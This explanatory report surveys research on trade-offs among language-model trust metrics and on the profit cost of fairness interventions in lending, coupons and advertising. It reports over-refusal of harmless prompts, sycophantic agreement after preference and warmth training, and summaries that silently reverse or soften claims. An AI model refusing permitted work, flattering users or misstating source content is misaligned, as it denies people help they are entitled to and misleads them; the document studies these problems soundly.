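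Reducing the resources a model needs can also lower several of its trust scores at once. Developers prune models, removing some of their internal weights, to make them cheaper to run. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, includes scores for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B before and after pruning. With one pruning method, fairness fell from 44.7% to 29.8%, robustness from 68.9% to 64.4%, privacy from 60.1% to 56.9% and ethics from 82.2% to 80.9%.

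Trust metrics are also far from perfectly correlated across models. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), an earlier benchmark with eight dimensions, GPT-4 scored best on three kinds of robustness, while Meta's Llama 2 scored best on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. When Steinle combined these scores, Llama 2 came first if they were weighted equally, but GPT-4 came first if robustness got most of the weight.

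Research on reasoning models shows that comparing different models can lead to a different conclusion from comparing one model before and after training. Reasoning models learn to write out a long series of steps before they answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it took as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen before and after other researchers had trained it to reason. The model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions before the training and 60.4% afterwards. Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 50.7% and 29.5%.

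Both findings can be right. The developers of the three safest models may have added good safety training after the reasoning training, and a ranking of finished models can't separate the effects of the two.

### Training on human preferences

Developers train most chatbots on human preferences, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers first train the model to imitate the chosen responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

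Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. It learns numbers that fit people's choices under the formula

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the two rewards differ by 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the better response 73% of the time. Finally, an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise the average of

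$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term penalises moving too far from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses, without a separate reward model.

The formula for preference training doesn't include any trust metric, so training improves a model on one of these metrics only if people tended to choose responses that do well on it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that responses matching a user's stated view often earn higher ratings, so training for high ratings can make a model less truthful.

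In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how preference training affects five dimensions of trustworthiness. They trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and one Llama model (7 billion), each on about 100,000 comparisons from a data set that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless.

| Dimension | What they measured | Effect of preference training |
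|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Immoral acts that the model failed to recognise | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with biased statements | Rose from below 40% to above 80% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 questions that invite common false answers | Fell by 25% on average |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the user had asked the model to protect | Rose by 12% on average |
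| Toxicity | Offensive text in the model's continuations | No clear change |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the change in privacy. The steps had opposite effects on toxicity. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the chosen responses therefore taught the models some toxic language, and training on comparisons between chosen and rejected responses then taught them to avoid it.

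Training may have improved the ethics scores and worsened the stereotype scores for the same reason, by making the models say yes more often. In the ethics test, the models were asked whether each of 983 immoral acts was against human morality, so the right answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, they were asked whether they agreed with biased statements, so yes was always wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they apply this explanation only to the stereotype results. Adding acceptable acts to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to judge conduct.

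The models were small even for 2024, and the preference data had no labels for most of these dimensions. The experiment shows that training on general preference data can make a model worse on dimensions the data doesn't label, but a developer who collects data on each dimension may not see the same losses.

### Safety training and reasoning

Huang and colleagues also tested whether safety training could restore the reasoning models' safety, and how it affected their reasoning. They trained one of the models, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The DirectRefusal set of responses contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the SafeChain set contained long reasoning. The reasoning score is average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

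| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

No version beats another on both measures, so all four are on the Pareto frontier. DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but here the data reduced the average score by 7 points.

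The loss of accuracy varied between models. On the science questions, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model by only 1 point, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses. With the third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain made both metrics worse, lowering accuracy by 8 points and raising harmful answers slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

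The experiment also tested a crude training method that ended with a stage of safety examples alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, and reports that better methods had reduced but not removed it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several of these methods, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

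Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing it. They trained models on harmful requests and reasoning problems together. GPT-4o graded the responses to harmful requests on whether the model assessed the danger, avoided harmful content, gave an answer that matched its reasoning, and offered useful advice.

At each step, their program computes one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_s\cdot g_r$ is negative, the program replaces the safety gradient with

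$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The program removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning. If the update would move the model 3 units in the direction that worsens reasoning and 4 units in a direction that doesn't affect it, the program keeps only the 4-unit move. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the skills used in the reasoning problems.

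| Size of model (parameters) | Average safety score | Average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.3 → 73.8 |

The averages barely changed, so a large loss of reasoning is not inevitable, but some individual scores did fall. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test dropped from 39.8 to 33.7. Training without the gradient correction lowered the final scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in that coding test, so the correction explains only part of the result. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

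### Refusals

Most safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score despite being useless. Sun, Huang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b, a model with strong safety training, refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts.

The 7-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²* had a similar problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested it and several competing models on harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones.

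| Safety training | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 99.0 | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.1 | 22.3% |

The paper's high safety scores for its 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. That version kept the reasoning ability its training had covered, but became much less willing to answer harmless questions, which the training had left out. Adding harmless examples to the training cut refusals of harmless prompts by 25 points and lowered the safety score by only 3. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as before any safety training. Ordinary customers would probably meet fewer refusals, because the test prompts were chosen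 to be confusing.

Part of the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from the metric. If two models are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but one refuses at the slightest suspicion, that model will score higher on safety and lower on usefulness. A model that gets better at telling the requests apart can improve on both. SAVeR² with harmless examples beats STAR-1 in both columns of the table, so switching to it from STAR-1 would improve both scores.

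Refusals can also make a model appear to improve on several trust metrics at once. Several tests in *TrustLLM*, including those of privacy and morally ambiguous situations, count a refusal as a good response. The Llama 2 models refused to answer 99.9% of the ambiguous moral questions. A developer could raise the scores for safety, privacy and ethics together just by making a model more reluctant to answer. *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* (2024) notes that models trained on human preferences consistently avoid some questions that contain sensitive language.

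### Warmer models make more errors

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly, partly because users like it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

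The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers.

| Questions about | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points.

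Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that the warm style caused most of the warm models' extra errors, though the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways. For example, the warm replies were written to include validating language, and a model that learns to validate people may also learn to agree with them. But that habit would not easily explain the extra errors on general-knowledge questions where the user had stated no belief.

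A developer could easily miss the warm models' drop in truthfulness. Four of the five did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a safety benchmark that tested only refusals would not have detected the drop.

A firm that doesn't train its own models can still instruct one to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper. The harm was smaller and less consistent than with training, but when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

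*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that warmth itself is not to blame for these declines, and that the problem may be applying it everywhere. It tests training data in which the tone is direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the subject. This seems reasonable for a business, since a customer who asks about a drug dose needs a different reply from one who wants to talk about a bad day.

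### Unfaithful summaries

*TrustLLM* rewards a model for correcting false claims, but some jobs require the model to repeat them. A hospital that uses a model to extract symptoms from clinical notes needs to know what the patient reported, even if it conflicts with medical knowledge. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can repeat false claims when the task requires it.

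They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are the same except that one makes a claim the model is expected to believe and the other makes a conflicting claim. The researchers asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise them, and another model judged the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note disagreeing with it. A model can therefore be faithful and still warn the reader. The main measure is

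$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{claim fits the model's beliefs}) - P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{claim conflicts with them})$$

When asked for a plain summary, every model had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, had the largest gap.

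Preference training seems to have caused much of this. Tulu 3, a family of open models, has public versions from each stage of training. The gap for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO). On documents about safety and social bias, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. In 46.9% of cases, the model after DPO reversed the claim without any indication to the reader.

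Models failed in different ways, which the gap doesn't distinguish. On the same kind of document, Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Both count as unfaithful, but users can see a refusal and find another way to do the job, whereas they have no reason to check a summary that silently reverses the claim.

Silent reversals may also be rarer in practice than in these tests, where the documents present each claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, mostly because they softened the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning first, silently reversed a claim.

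To find out how much safety training contributes, the researchers trained an 8-billion Llama model with and without safety data and kept everything else the same. These are the results after DPO:

| Training data | Safety score | Capability score | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 21.8 points |
| Without safety data | 48.4 | 59.1 | 20.2 points |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 32 points and the gap by less than 2. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on documents about safety and social bias but fell slightly on factual and mathematical ones. Safety data therefore explain some of the unfaithfulness on sensitive subjects but little of the total, so removing them would be a poor way to make a model more faithful.

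The table is also evidence against the safety tax, because the model trained with safety data scored 5 points higher on capability. One likely reason this result differs from Huang and colleagues' is that this model learned from safety examples mixed with many others, whereas they trained theirs on safety examples alone at the end.

Telling models to be faithful helped most of the 15 that Zahraei and colleagues tried, but five got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. With the instruction, which ruled out adding any opinion or judgement, its faithfulness on sensitive documents fell by 26 points.

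Changing the preference data worked better. The researchers rebuilt the DPO response pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed claims were preferred, then repeated the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

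## Profit estimates from company data

Accuracy is a poor guide to profit, so some researchers have trained models on records from lenders and retailers, with and without a fairness intervention, and assigned a monetary value to each right and wrong decision. Their profit estimates depend on those values as well as on the data. None of the studies below measured robustness or privacy.

### Eight interventions in credit scoring

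*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), the credit-scoring study that McCormack and Bendechache cite, is among the most detailed. It used seven sets of loan records, ranging from 1,000 German applicants to 307,511 customers of the lender Home Credit. Default rates ranged from 4% to 33% across the sets. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up between 2% and 20% of each set.

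For each data set, the researchers trained four ordinary types of model (logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting) and tuned them for profit. They then tried eight fairness interventions. Five alter the data before training or the scores and decisions afterwards, so they work with any of the four types. The other three replace the model with one trained to be fair. The researchers tested everything on the 40% of records they had held back.

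They calculated profit per euro as

$$\text{profit} = C\,(G_{\text{approved}} - G_{\text{refused}}) - B\,D_{\text{approved}}$$

Here $G_{\text{approved}}$ is the share of all applicants who would repay and are approved, and $G_{\text{refused}}$ is the share who would repay but are refused. $D_{\text{approved}}$ is the share who get a loan and default. The return $C$ is 0.2664, so a lender earns about 27 cents on each euro lent to a borrower who repays. For the loss $B$, the researchers assumed that a lender loses nothing in 55% of defaults and the whole loan in 10%, with losses in the other 35% spread evenly in between. The average loss is then 27.5 cents per euro lent to a borrower who defaults. Both assumptions come from earlier research and are the same for all seven data sets.

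| Intervention | How it works | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that are linked to age group | −4% | −9% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Trains the model under a limit on unfairness | −7% | +21% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the data so that they no longer reveal age group | −11% | −5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model so that a second model can't guess age group from its output | −14% | −3% |
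| Reweighing | Gives some combinations of age group and outcome more weight | −23% | −61% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the scores separately for each age group | −27% | +108% |
| Reject option classification | Approves younger and refuses older applicants in uncertain cases | −31% | −75% |
| Equalised odds processor | Sets cut-offs meant to equalise error rates | −60% | +11% |

(Changes are averages relative to the ordinary models. A minus sign in the last column means a narrower gap.)

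The interventions cut profit by 22% on average but reduced the AUC by only 4%. The AUC, a common measure of prediction, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen defaulter. A bank that tracked only the AUC would have missed most of the lost profit.

Three of the eight interventions widened the gap, so the 22% figure does not measure the cost of fairness. The most expensive intervention lost 60% of the profit and made error rates less equal, although it is meant to equalise them. The two that narrowed the gap by more than half cost 23% and 31% of the profit. The mildest intervention would have cost a bank 4% of its profit for a small improvement.

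Models with more equal error rates (separation) nearly always had more equal approval rates (independence) too, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so one intervention could improve both. Sufficiency got worse under every intervention, and the gap more than doubled on average. Kozodoi and colleagues regard sufficiency as less important for lending, since a lender can satisfy it while refusing many more good payers in one group than in the other. A reader who considers sufficiency just as important would see a conflict between fairness metrics in these results.

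### When fairness is cheap

The study's more optimistic result comes from the Pareto frontiers that Kozodoi and colleagues drew for each data set from every model's profit and error-rate gap. Moving from the most profitable model to one with a gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, while closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost.

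A gap of 0.2 is an easy target, though. It would allow a bank to approve 80% of older applicants who would repay and only 60% of younger ones, with a similar difference among those who would default. The average ordinary model already had a gap below 0.2 on three of the seven data sets. On the data set with the largest gap, it was 0.41.

Even a gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean that two groups are treated equally. The study's formula adds the difference in approval rates among people who would default to the difference among people who would repay, and takes the absolute value only after adding them. Suppose that, among people who would repay, a bank's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for younger people than for older people, and that among people who would default it is 20 points higher. The two differences cancel out and the gap is zero, although the bank makes more mistakes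 of both kinds about younger people.

To keep the cost this low, the bank must also pick the right model. The frontier for each data set shows the best of more than 100 models, chosen using the same test records as the reported profit, and some of those models did well by luck. If 115 models would all earn 4 cents per euro in the long run, and chance moves each test result by about 0.3 cents, the best result will be nearly 4.8 cents. A bank has to choose its model before it knows how new customers will behave, so it should expect less profit or a wider gap than the frontier shows. Luck also raises the result of the most profitable unfair model, so the 4.9% could be too high or too low.

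The averages hide large differences between data sets. These rows compare an intervention with the ordinary models on the same data:

| Data | Intervention | Profit per euro (cents) | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Reweighing | 6.4 → 7.3 | 0.09 → 0.04 |
| Give Me Some Credit (a competition data set) | Reweighing | 4.1 → 4.2 | 0.14 → 0.04 |
| UK lender | Reject option | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.21 → 0.02 |
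| Germany | Reweighing | 4.9 → 2.5 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| PAKDD (a competition data set) | Reweighing | 1.4 → 0.8 | 0.41 → 0.07 |

In the first two rows, profit and fairness both improved. In the third, the fairness gap almost disappeared with no loss of profit. The German lender would have lost half its profit for almost no improvement in fairness, but that result is unreliable because it comes from only 1,000 applicants. The gain in Taiwan may reflect a weak starting point, since reweighing also improved the average AUC there.

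### Problems with the profit figures

The profit formula subtracts 27 cents for every good applicant the lender refuses, although this missed opportunity would not appear as a loss in the lender's accounts. Counting it makes profit look smaller and changes in profit look larger. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay, and a lender approves 60 of those 80 along with 5 people who default. If a fairness intervention makes the lender refuse 5 more good payers, profit falls by 29% under the formula but would fall by 9% in the accounts.

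The formula is also hard to reconcile with the published results. In the Home Credit data, 92% of borrowers repaid, so a lender that approved everyone would earn about 22 cents per euro under the formula. The average ordinary model in the study earned 3.7 cents. All seven data sets show this gap to some degree. Approving everyone would also give both age groups identical error rates, so the fairest policy would earn more than the average of any method the study tested. Either the study did not calculate profit with its stated formula, or its ordinary models were far from the most profitable available. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. A smaller puzzle is that the appendix shows the prejudice remover earning more than the average ordinary model on five of the seven data sets, despite its reported average loss of 4%.

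A later study, Moldovan's *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022), found much smaller profit losses with some of the same methods. It tested 12 interventions on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again treating people under 25 as the protected group. After talking to the bank's staff, Moldovan assumed that the bank earned 34% on a good loan and lost 90% of a bad one, over three times the average loss that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed.

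| Method | Profit | Approval rate of younger applicants as a share of older applicants' rate |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.321 | 18% |
| Reweighing | 0.319 | 82% |
| Reject option classification | 0.313 | 98% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.289 | 87% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.270 | 96% |

In Moldovan's study, reweighing raised the relative approval rate of younger applicants from 18% to 82% and reduced profit by less than 1%. The other ten interventions, apart from the reject option, reduced profit by between 10% and 16%. In the credit-scoring study by Kozodoi and colleagues, reweighing reduced profit by 23%.

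However, Moldovan's figures appear to be profit per loan approved. If the bank approved all applicants, 5.7% of whom default, it would earn 0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9, or 0.269 per loan. Moldovan reports the same profit for a method whose predictions were no better than treating everyone alike. A bank can raise its profit per loan by lending less, even if its total profit falls. A bank using the model without an intervention would have to approve at least 84% of applicants to earn as much in total as it would by approving everyone. So an intervention that lowers profit per loan by 2% could raise or lower the bank's total profit, depending on how many loans it adds.

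### Coupons for online shoppers

Researchers have also estimated the cost of fairness for Digitec Galaxus, the largest online retailer in Switzerland. They trained a model to predict which visitors would leave the website without buying anything, so that the shop could offer them a coupon. They then used typical industry profit margins to estimate how much the shop loses from an unnecessary coupon or a lost sale. A missed chance to offer a man a coupon cost the most, at \$4.24, because men tended to spend more.

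The ordinary model offered coupons to a larger share of men than of women, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The researchers applied reject option classification in women's favour.

| Model | Gap in coupon rates | Cost of mistakes per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7 points | \$0.508 |
| Adjusted for equal coupon rates | 0.1 points | \$0.551 |

The cost of wrong predictions rose by 8.5%, or by 9.1% when the researchers aimed for equal error rates instead. This doesn't mean that the shop's profit would fall by 9%. Predictions became only slightly less accurate. Most of the extra cost came from withholding coupons from men who then left without buying.

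Better prediction could remove only part of this cost. The researchers calculated that adjusting even an error-free model to give men and women coupons at equal rates would cost 2.1 cents per visit, about half of the 4.3 cents they found. Women were more likely than men to buy without a coupon, so equal rates would mean giving some women coupons they didn't need.

The estimate is rough because it uses only 400 visits from one week in 2019, about four-fifths of them by men, and each test used only 80 visits. The researchers repeated the test 30 times, but on different divisions of the same 400 visits. The ordinary model already met the four-fifths rule, a common legal guideline under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. A shop that aimed only to meet that rule would have had no extra cost.

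*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) criticises studies of the cost of fairness, including this one, for ignoring the selection rate, the share of people who get the benefit. The shop's model offered coupons on roughly 90% of visits. The public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied could help only a few people and lost almost no precision when they became fairer. A cost measured at one selection rate may not apply at another.

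### Mortgages

Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, argue that a lender should compare an algorithm's trade-offs with those of other ways to make the same decisions, rather than test the algorithm against an absolute standard of fairness. They demonstrate this using public records of US mortgage applications from 2011.

A lender could use such a comparison to rule out an algorithm that is worse than another on both counts. But Moldovan objects that Lee and Floridi assume lenders want to maximise the value of the loans they make. A lender with that aim would prefer a risky loan of \$400,000 to a safe one of \$300,000, even if it expected to lose money on the larger loan. The mortgage study therefore measures the trade-off between fairness and the volume of lending, and a lender would need repayment data to estimate profit from the results.

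### Advertisements for jobs and housing

Which fairness criterion a company chooses can matter more than whether it adopts one. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated a platform that decides whether to show a user a job advertisement or something else. The platform earns $\alpha$ if the user clicks on the job advertisement and $\beta$ if it shows the alternative. To maximise revenue, it shows the job advertisement whenever the user's chance of clicking is above $\beta/\alpha$. The researchers used no company data. They drew click rates at random for 1,000 men and 1,000 women and repeated each simulation 30 times.

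In one scenario, a click was worth 1 and the alternative 0.03, so the platform showed the job advertisement to anyone with more than a 3% chance of clicking. Men clicked 4.8% of the time on average and women 0.5%. These are the platform's losses under different criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The same share of men and women see the advertisement | 4% |
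| Equal opportunity | Of those who would click, the same share of men and women see it | About 0.01% |
| Predictive parity | Of those who see it, the same share of men and women click | About 0.01% |

Independence is expensive here because few women pass the 3% threshold. To equalise exposure, the platform has to show the advertisement to women who are unlikely to click, hide it from men who are likely to, or both. If it shows the advertisement to a woman with a 1% chance of clicking, its expected revenue is 0.01 and it gives up 0.03. The other two criteria take clicks into account, and the revenue-maximising policy already nearly satisfied them.

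This difference disappears when men and women are equally interested but other advertisers pay more to reach women. Baumann and colleagues found that every criterion then costs the same, because meeting one of them meets them all. If competition for women's attention is strong enough, the cheapest way to be fair is to show the advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women, which philosophers call levelling down. The researchers could prevent this by requiring the platform to show the advertisement as often as before, so the platform bears the cost.

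An earlier study, *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019), presents an auction that limits differences in exposure and reports only a minor loss of revenue, even with perfectly equal exposure. Neither study accounts for how advertisers might react, and they may spend less if their ads reach fewer of the people they want.

Meta's advertising system provides real prices. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring the audience for each housing advertisement closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. It does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested these adjustments by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which turned on the adjustments.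 Each advertisement had a budget of \$20 and ran for a day.

The system worked as a fairness intervention. Without it, the racial mix of the audience differed from the target by more than 10% in all 18 tests of race. With it, the difference was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. Because the advertiser's budget was fixed, the advertiser and the people who didn't see the advertisement were worse off. For one product, a hair treatment, four of six tests showed levelling down, with fewer people reached in both groups.

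Much of this cost seems to come from the method. Imana and colleagues also split the \$20 into four separate campaigns of \$5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers might be unable to do this, because they often don't know their audience's race. The researchers repeated each test on three audiences, but competing advertisers may still have affected some results, because the two versions of each advertisement had to go to different groups of people.

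### The search for less discriminatory models

Since equally profitable models can differ in fairness, a lender may be able to reduce discrimination by training more models and choosing the fairest of the good ones. Lawyers call the result a less discriminatory algorithm. Suppose a lender can train many equally accurate models whose gaps in approval rates are spread evenly between 10 and 20 percentage points. If it trains one, it should expect a gap of 15 points. If it trains nine and picks the one with the smallest gap, it should expect about 11 points, and with 99 models about 10.1, so the first few models bring most of the benefit.

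*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search for a fairer model as a stopping problem. A lender should keep training models as long as it expects another one to reduce the gap by enough to justify the effort. This rule would limit a duty to search, which sceptics worry would never end because the next model might always be fairer. In the paper's example, going from 9 models to 99 would reduce the gap by less than one point. The lender should also measure the chosen model's gap on new data, since the smallest of 99 measured gaps will be small partly by luck.

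*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports a practical test of this idea at Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning and unusual data about applicants to decide who gets a loan. After concerns about discrimination, Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model and look for fairer alternatives that predicted equally well.

The monitor had to decide when two models predict equally well. It proposed an "uncertainty interval", a range around the accuracy of Upstart's model. It argued that any alternative within this range would serve the company's purposes, because Upstart had already accepted a model with that much uncertainty. Upstart replied that the alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate and declined to adopt the monitor's approach, and the two sides reached an impasse. Upstart had also changed its model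 before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

If a model is right about 90% of 10,000 past loans, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 89.4% and 90.6%. An alternative that scores 89.5% might be just as good, but it is more likely to be slightly worse. If the difference of half a percentage point is real, a lender with a million applications will make 5,000 more mistakes with the alternative. Comparing the two models on more loans would narrow the range. The lender could also convert the difference in accuracy into money and compare it with the reduction in the gap, which would be more useful than arguing about whether the models are equal.

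### What US law asks of lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to let traits such as race, religion and, with some exceptions, age influence their decisions. Interventions that use an applicant's group in the decision, such as reject option classification, are therefore legally risky.

A lender can also face a claim that a neutral policy harms one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), as of December 2024 a lender could defend its policy by showing a business need, but the person suing could still win by identifying an alternative that served the lender's goals equally well and did less harm. Several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing their algorithms.

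Officials have disagreed about whether a company can be required to use a less discriminatory alternative that costs more. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the US housing department changed its position after 2020 and said that some added cost would not by itself rule an alternative out. A lender might then have to accept a small loss of profit, whereas under a stricter test for alternatives it would have to switch only if the fairer model earned as much as its current one.

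In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. A lender in late 2026 therefore can't rely on the 2024 guidance to know what federal regulators expect, and state rules may differ.

### Costs and benefits missing from the estimates

Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they rejected, so researchers have to guess how newly approved applicants would behave, usually by assuming that they resemble past borrowers with similar data. The resulting estimate will be too optimistic if loan officers approved only the most promising young applicants for reasons that the data don't record, because the others will default more often than the model predicts. It will be too pessimistic if officers rejected good young applicants out of prejudice.

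The estimates also assume that customers' behaviour will not change. Shoppers who discover that leaving the website brings a coupon may start leaving on purpose, and borrowers who feel fairly treated may return for another loan. The coupon study had to assume how often a coupon would lead to a sale. A live test can measure these reactions, at least in the short run.

None of these studies includes legal risk, which could outweigh the losses they report. Suppose a lender earns 10 million euros a year and would give up 4.9% of that, or 490,000 euros, to narrow its error-rate gap. If leaving the gap alone carries a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs 10 million euros, the expected loss is 500,000 euros a year. This result depends on the probability of a lawsuit, which nobody knows well and which changes when a government changes its enforcement policy.

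Finally, fairness methods take work to put in place. Kozodoi and colleagues note that replacing a bank's scoring model with one trained to be fair may require a regulator's approval, while adjusting the decisions of an existing model is easier but tends to reduce profit more. Moldovan found that one method was too slow to handle more than a handful of the data's variables, and that another gave different results each time it ran. For a small lender, the staff time needed to get such methods working could cost more than the profit lost on loans, while a large lender can spread that cost over many more customers.

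## Randomised trials in live products and with users

Anyone estimating profits has to assume how customers will react to a changed model. A firm can measure the reaction with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, such as age, income and how often they use the product. If their behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

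### Gender in LinkedIn's rankings

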